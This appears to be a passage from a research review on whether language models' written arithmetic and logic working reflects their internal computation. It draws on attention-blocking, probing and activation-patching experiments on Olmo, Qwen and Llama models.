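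Dalton tested the final version of Olmo by blocking its attention to parts of its written addition. Blocking a statement that applies a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", changed the digit in that column only slightly more often than blocking a random statement. The model could probably still get the carry from the previous statement, where it had worked the carry out. Blocking both statements lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair lowered it to 78.6%. Blocking the two carry statements also affected other digits and kept the model from finishing some answers, so the missing carry may not explain the whole drop.

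Dalton also gave models ten problems they could solve without working, each with complete working that led to a wrong answer. An early version of Olmo repeated the wrong answer all ten times. The final version repeated it seven times and gave the correct answer three times. The three correct answers are ambiguous in the same way as a total of 4,898 after an altered row, because the model may have found the error or ignored the working.

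### When the intermediate numbers become decodable

If a model worked out the answer before writing anything, a probe might find it at the end of the question. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested for this in nine models, using small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The researchers trained a linear probe for each variable at every token and layer, and made sure that no sum appeared in both the training and test problems.

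Before the models began writing out their steps, the best probes for B were 29% to 67% accurate, depending on the model, and the best probes for A were only 18% to 26% accurate. While the models wrote the steps, both rose above 93% in every model. Probes could typically decode each value only a few tokens before the model wrote it. In a version with an irrelevant third variable, C, no probe for C exceeded the 90% threshold at any point in any model.

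Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to find which text each number depended on. When Qwen2.5-7B was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", replacing the hidden states at "B = 5" with those from another problem usually changed the number it wrote. Replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3", in either the question or the working, had little effect. The model evidently used the 5 it had already written rather than adding 2 and 3 again.

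Hong and colleagues' test can't distinguish correcting an altered row from recalling or recomputing the total. To tell them apart in 62 × 79, one could patch the hidden states at the written 558, at the factors beside it, and at the original operands, one at a time. If only the operands affected the total, the model would be recalling or recomputing it. If the factors beside the altered row also affected the total, the model would more likely be correcting the row. Separating recall from recomputation would still require finding intermediate numbers inside the model and changing them.

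Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect how these models reach their answers. Their evidence supports this well for their problems, where every value is a single digit that later steps can copy, but it doesn't show that models will add two long rows they have written. A model can also rely on written steps even when it could often answer without them. Qwen2.5-7B answered 77.8% of the two-step problems correctly when it had to skip writing the steps, yet it relied on them when they were there.

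Dalton's probes for written column addition were much less successful. Each read one token of Olmo's text and predicted the carry into a column, the carry out of it, or its result digit. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over the 32 layers at an early training stage and at the final one.

| Target | Always guessing the most common value | End of the question | Two-thirds through the working | At the final answer's digits |
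|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming carry | 57 | 71.1 / 73.8 | 57.2 / 60.8 | 66.9 / 63.0 |
| Outgoing carry | 55 | 72.2 / 72.7 | 58.0 / 57.1 | 74.9 / 72.2 |
| Result digit | 25 | 22.8 / 22.7 | 19.4 / 20.6 | Not tested |

Partway through the working, the probes for carries do barely better than guessing, but this is only weak evidence that Olmo doesn't use carries. At the two-thirds point, the model may be adding the tens in one problem and the thousands in another, so a single probe has to cover many stages of the calculation. Kudo and colleagues avoided this by giving every problem the same layout. The model can also attend to a carry it has already written, so it doesn't need to keep the carry in the hidden state of every later token.

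The answer digit alone could explain the higher scores for the outgoing carry at the answer's digits. With random digits, guessing a carry when the answer digit is 4 or less, and no carry otherwise, would be right 75% of the time.

Dalton doesn't take the success of the carry probes as evidence that the model uses the information they decode. The probes for the result digit did worse than guessing, so there is no successful decoding to interpret.

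### A readable answer need not be a decision

Just before a model writes a number, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. A probe that finds the number there may therefore be detecting what the model is about to write rather than the answer it has settled on. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two using logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They picked places where the model was about to name a wrong one, had not yet named the right one, and later answered correctly.

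At these places in Qwen3.5-4B's working, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to write 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%). The same type of probe, trained to find the eventual answer, was right only 22.1% of the time, close to its chance level of 18.6%. Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result.

The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about multiple-choice questions. Probes could read both the next option it would mention and its final answer, but they read the final answer much more easily. The two experiments differed in model, task, probe type and choice of positions, so Han and colleagues can't say which difference caused the reversal. They add that even a strong readout of the final answer doesn't show when the model committed to it.

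They also ran an exploratory test of what the decoded information does, replacing the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed. They draw no causal conclusion about decisions because this result doesn't prove that the final answer is independent of the replaced state, and their other intervention failed its own check.

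Dalton interrupted models' written working on arithmetic problems and asked for the answer at once. On 100 additions, the two versions of Olmo answered 99% and 98% correctly before any working, 17% to 22% after two-thirds of it, and 89% to 96% after all of it. This drop and recovery suggests that being able to give the answer at some point doesn't show that a model has settled on it. Dalton suggests that unfinished working makes the models more likely to output intermediate numbers, even if the information needed for the answer is still present.

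The probes of Kudo and colleagues can't separate these possibilities, because they succeed just before the model writes the number they predict. Long multiplication allows a better test, because the model writes partial products before the total. Just before a model writes 558, one could train one probe for 558 and another for the digits of 4,898. If only the first succeeded, the probes would have found no sign of the total at that point. If both did, the model might have computed the total before writing the first row. The next test would be to change the total inside the model and see whether it still writes 4,898 as the sum of 558 and 4,340.
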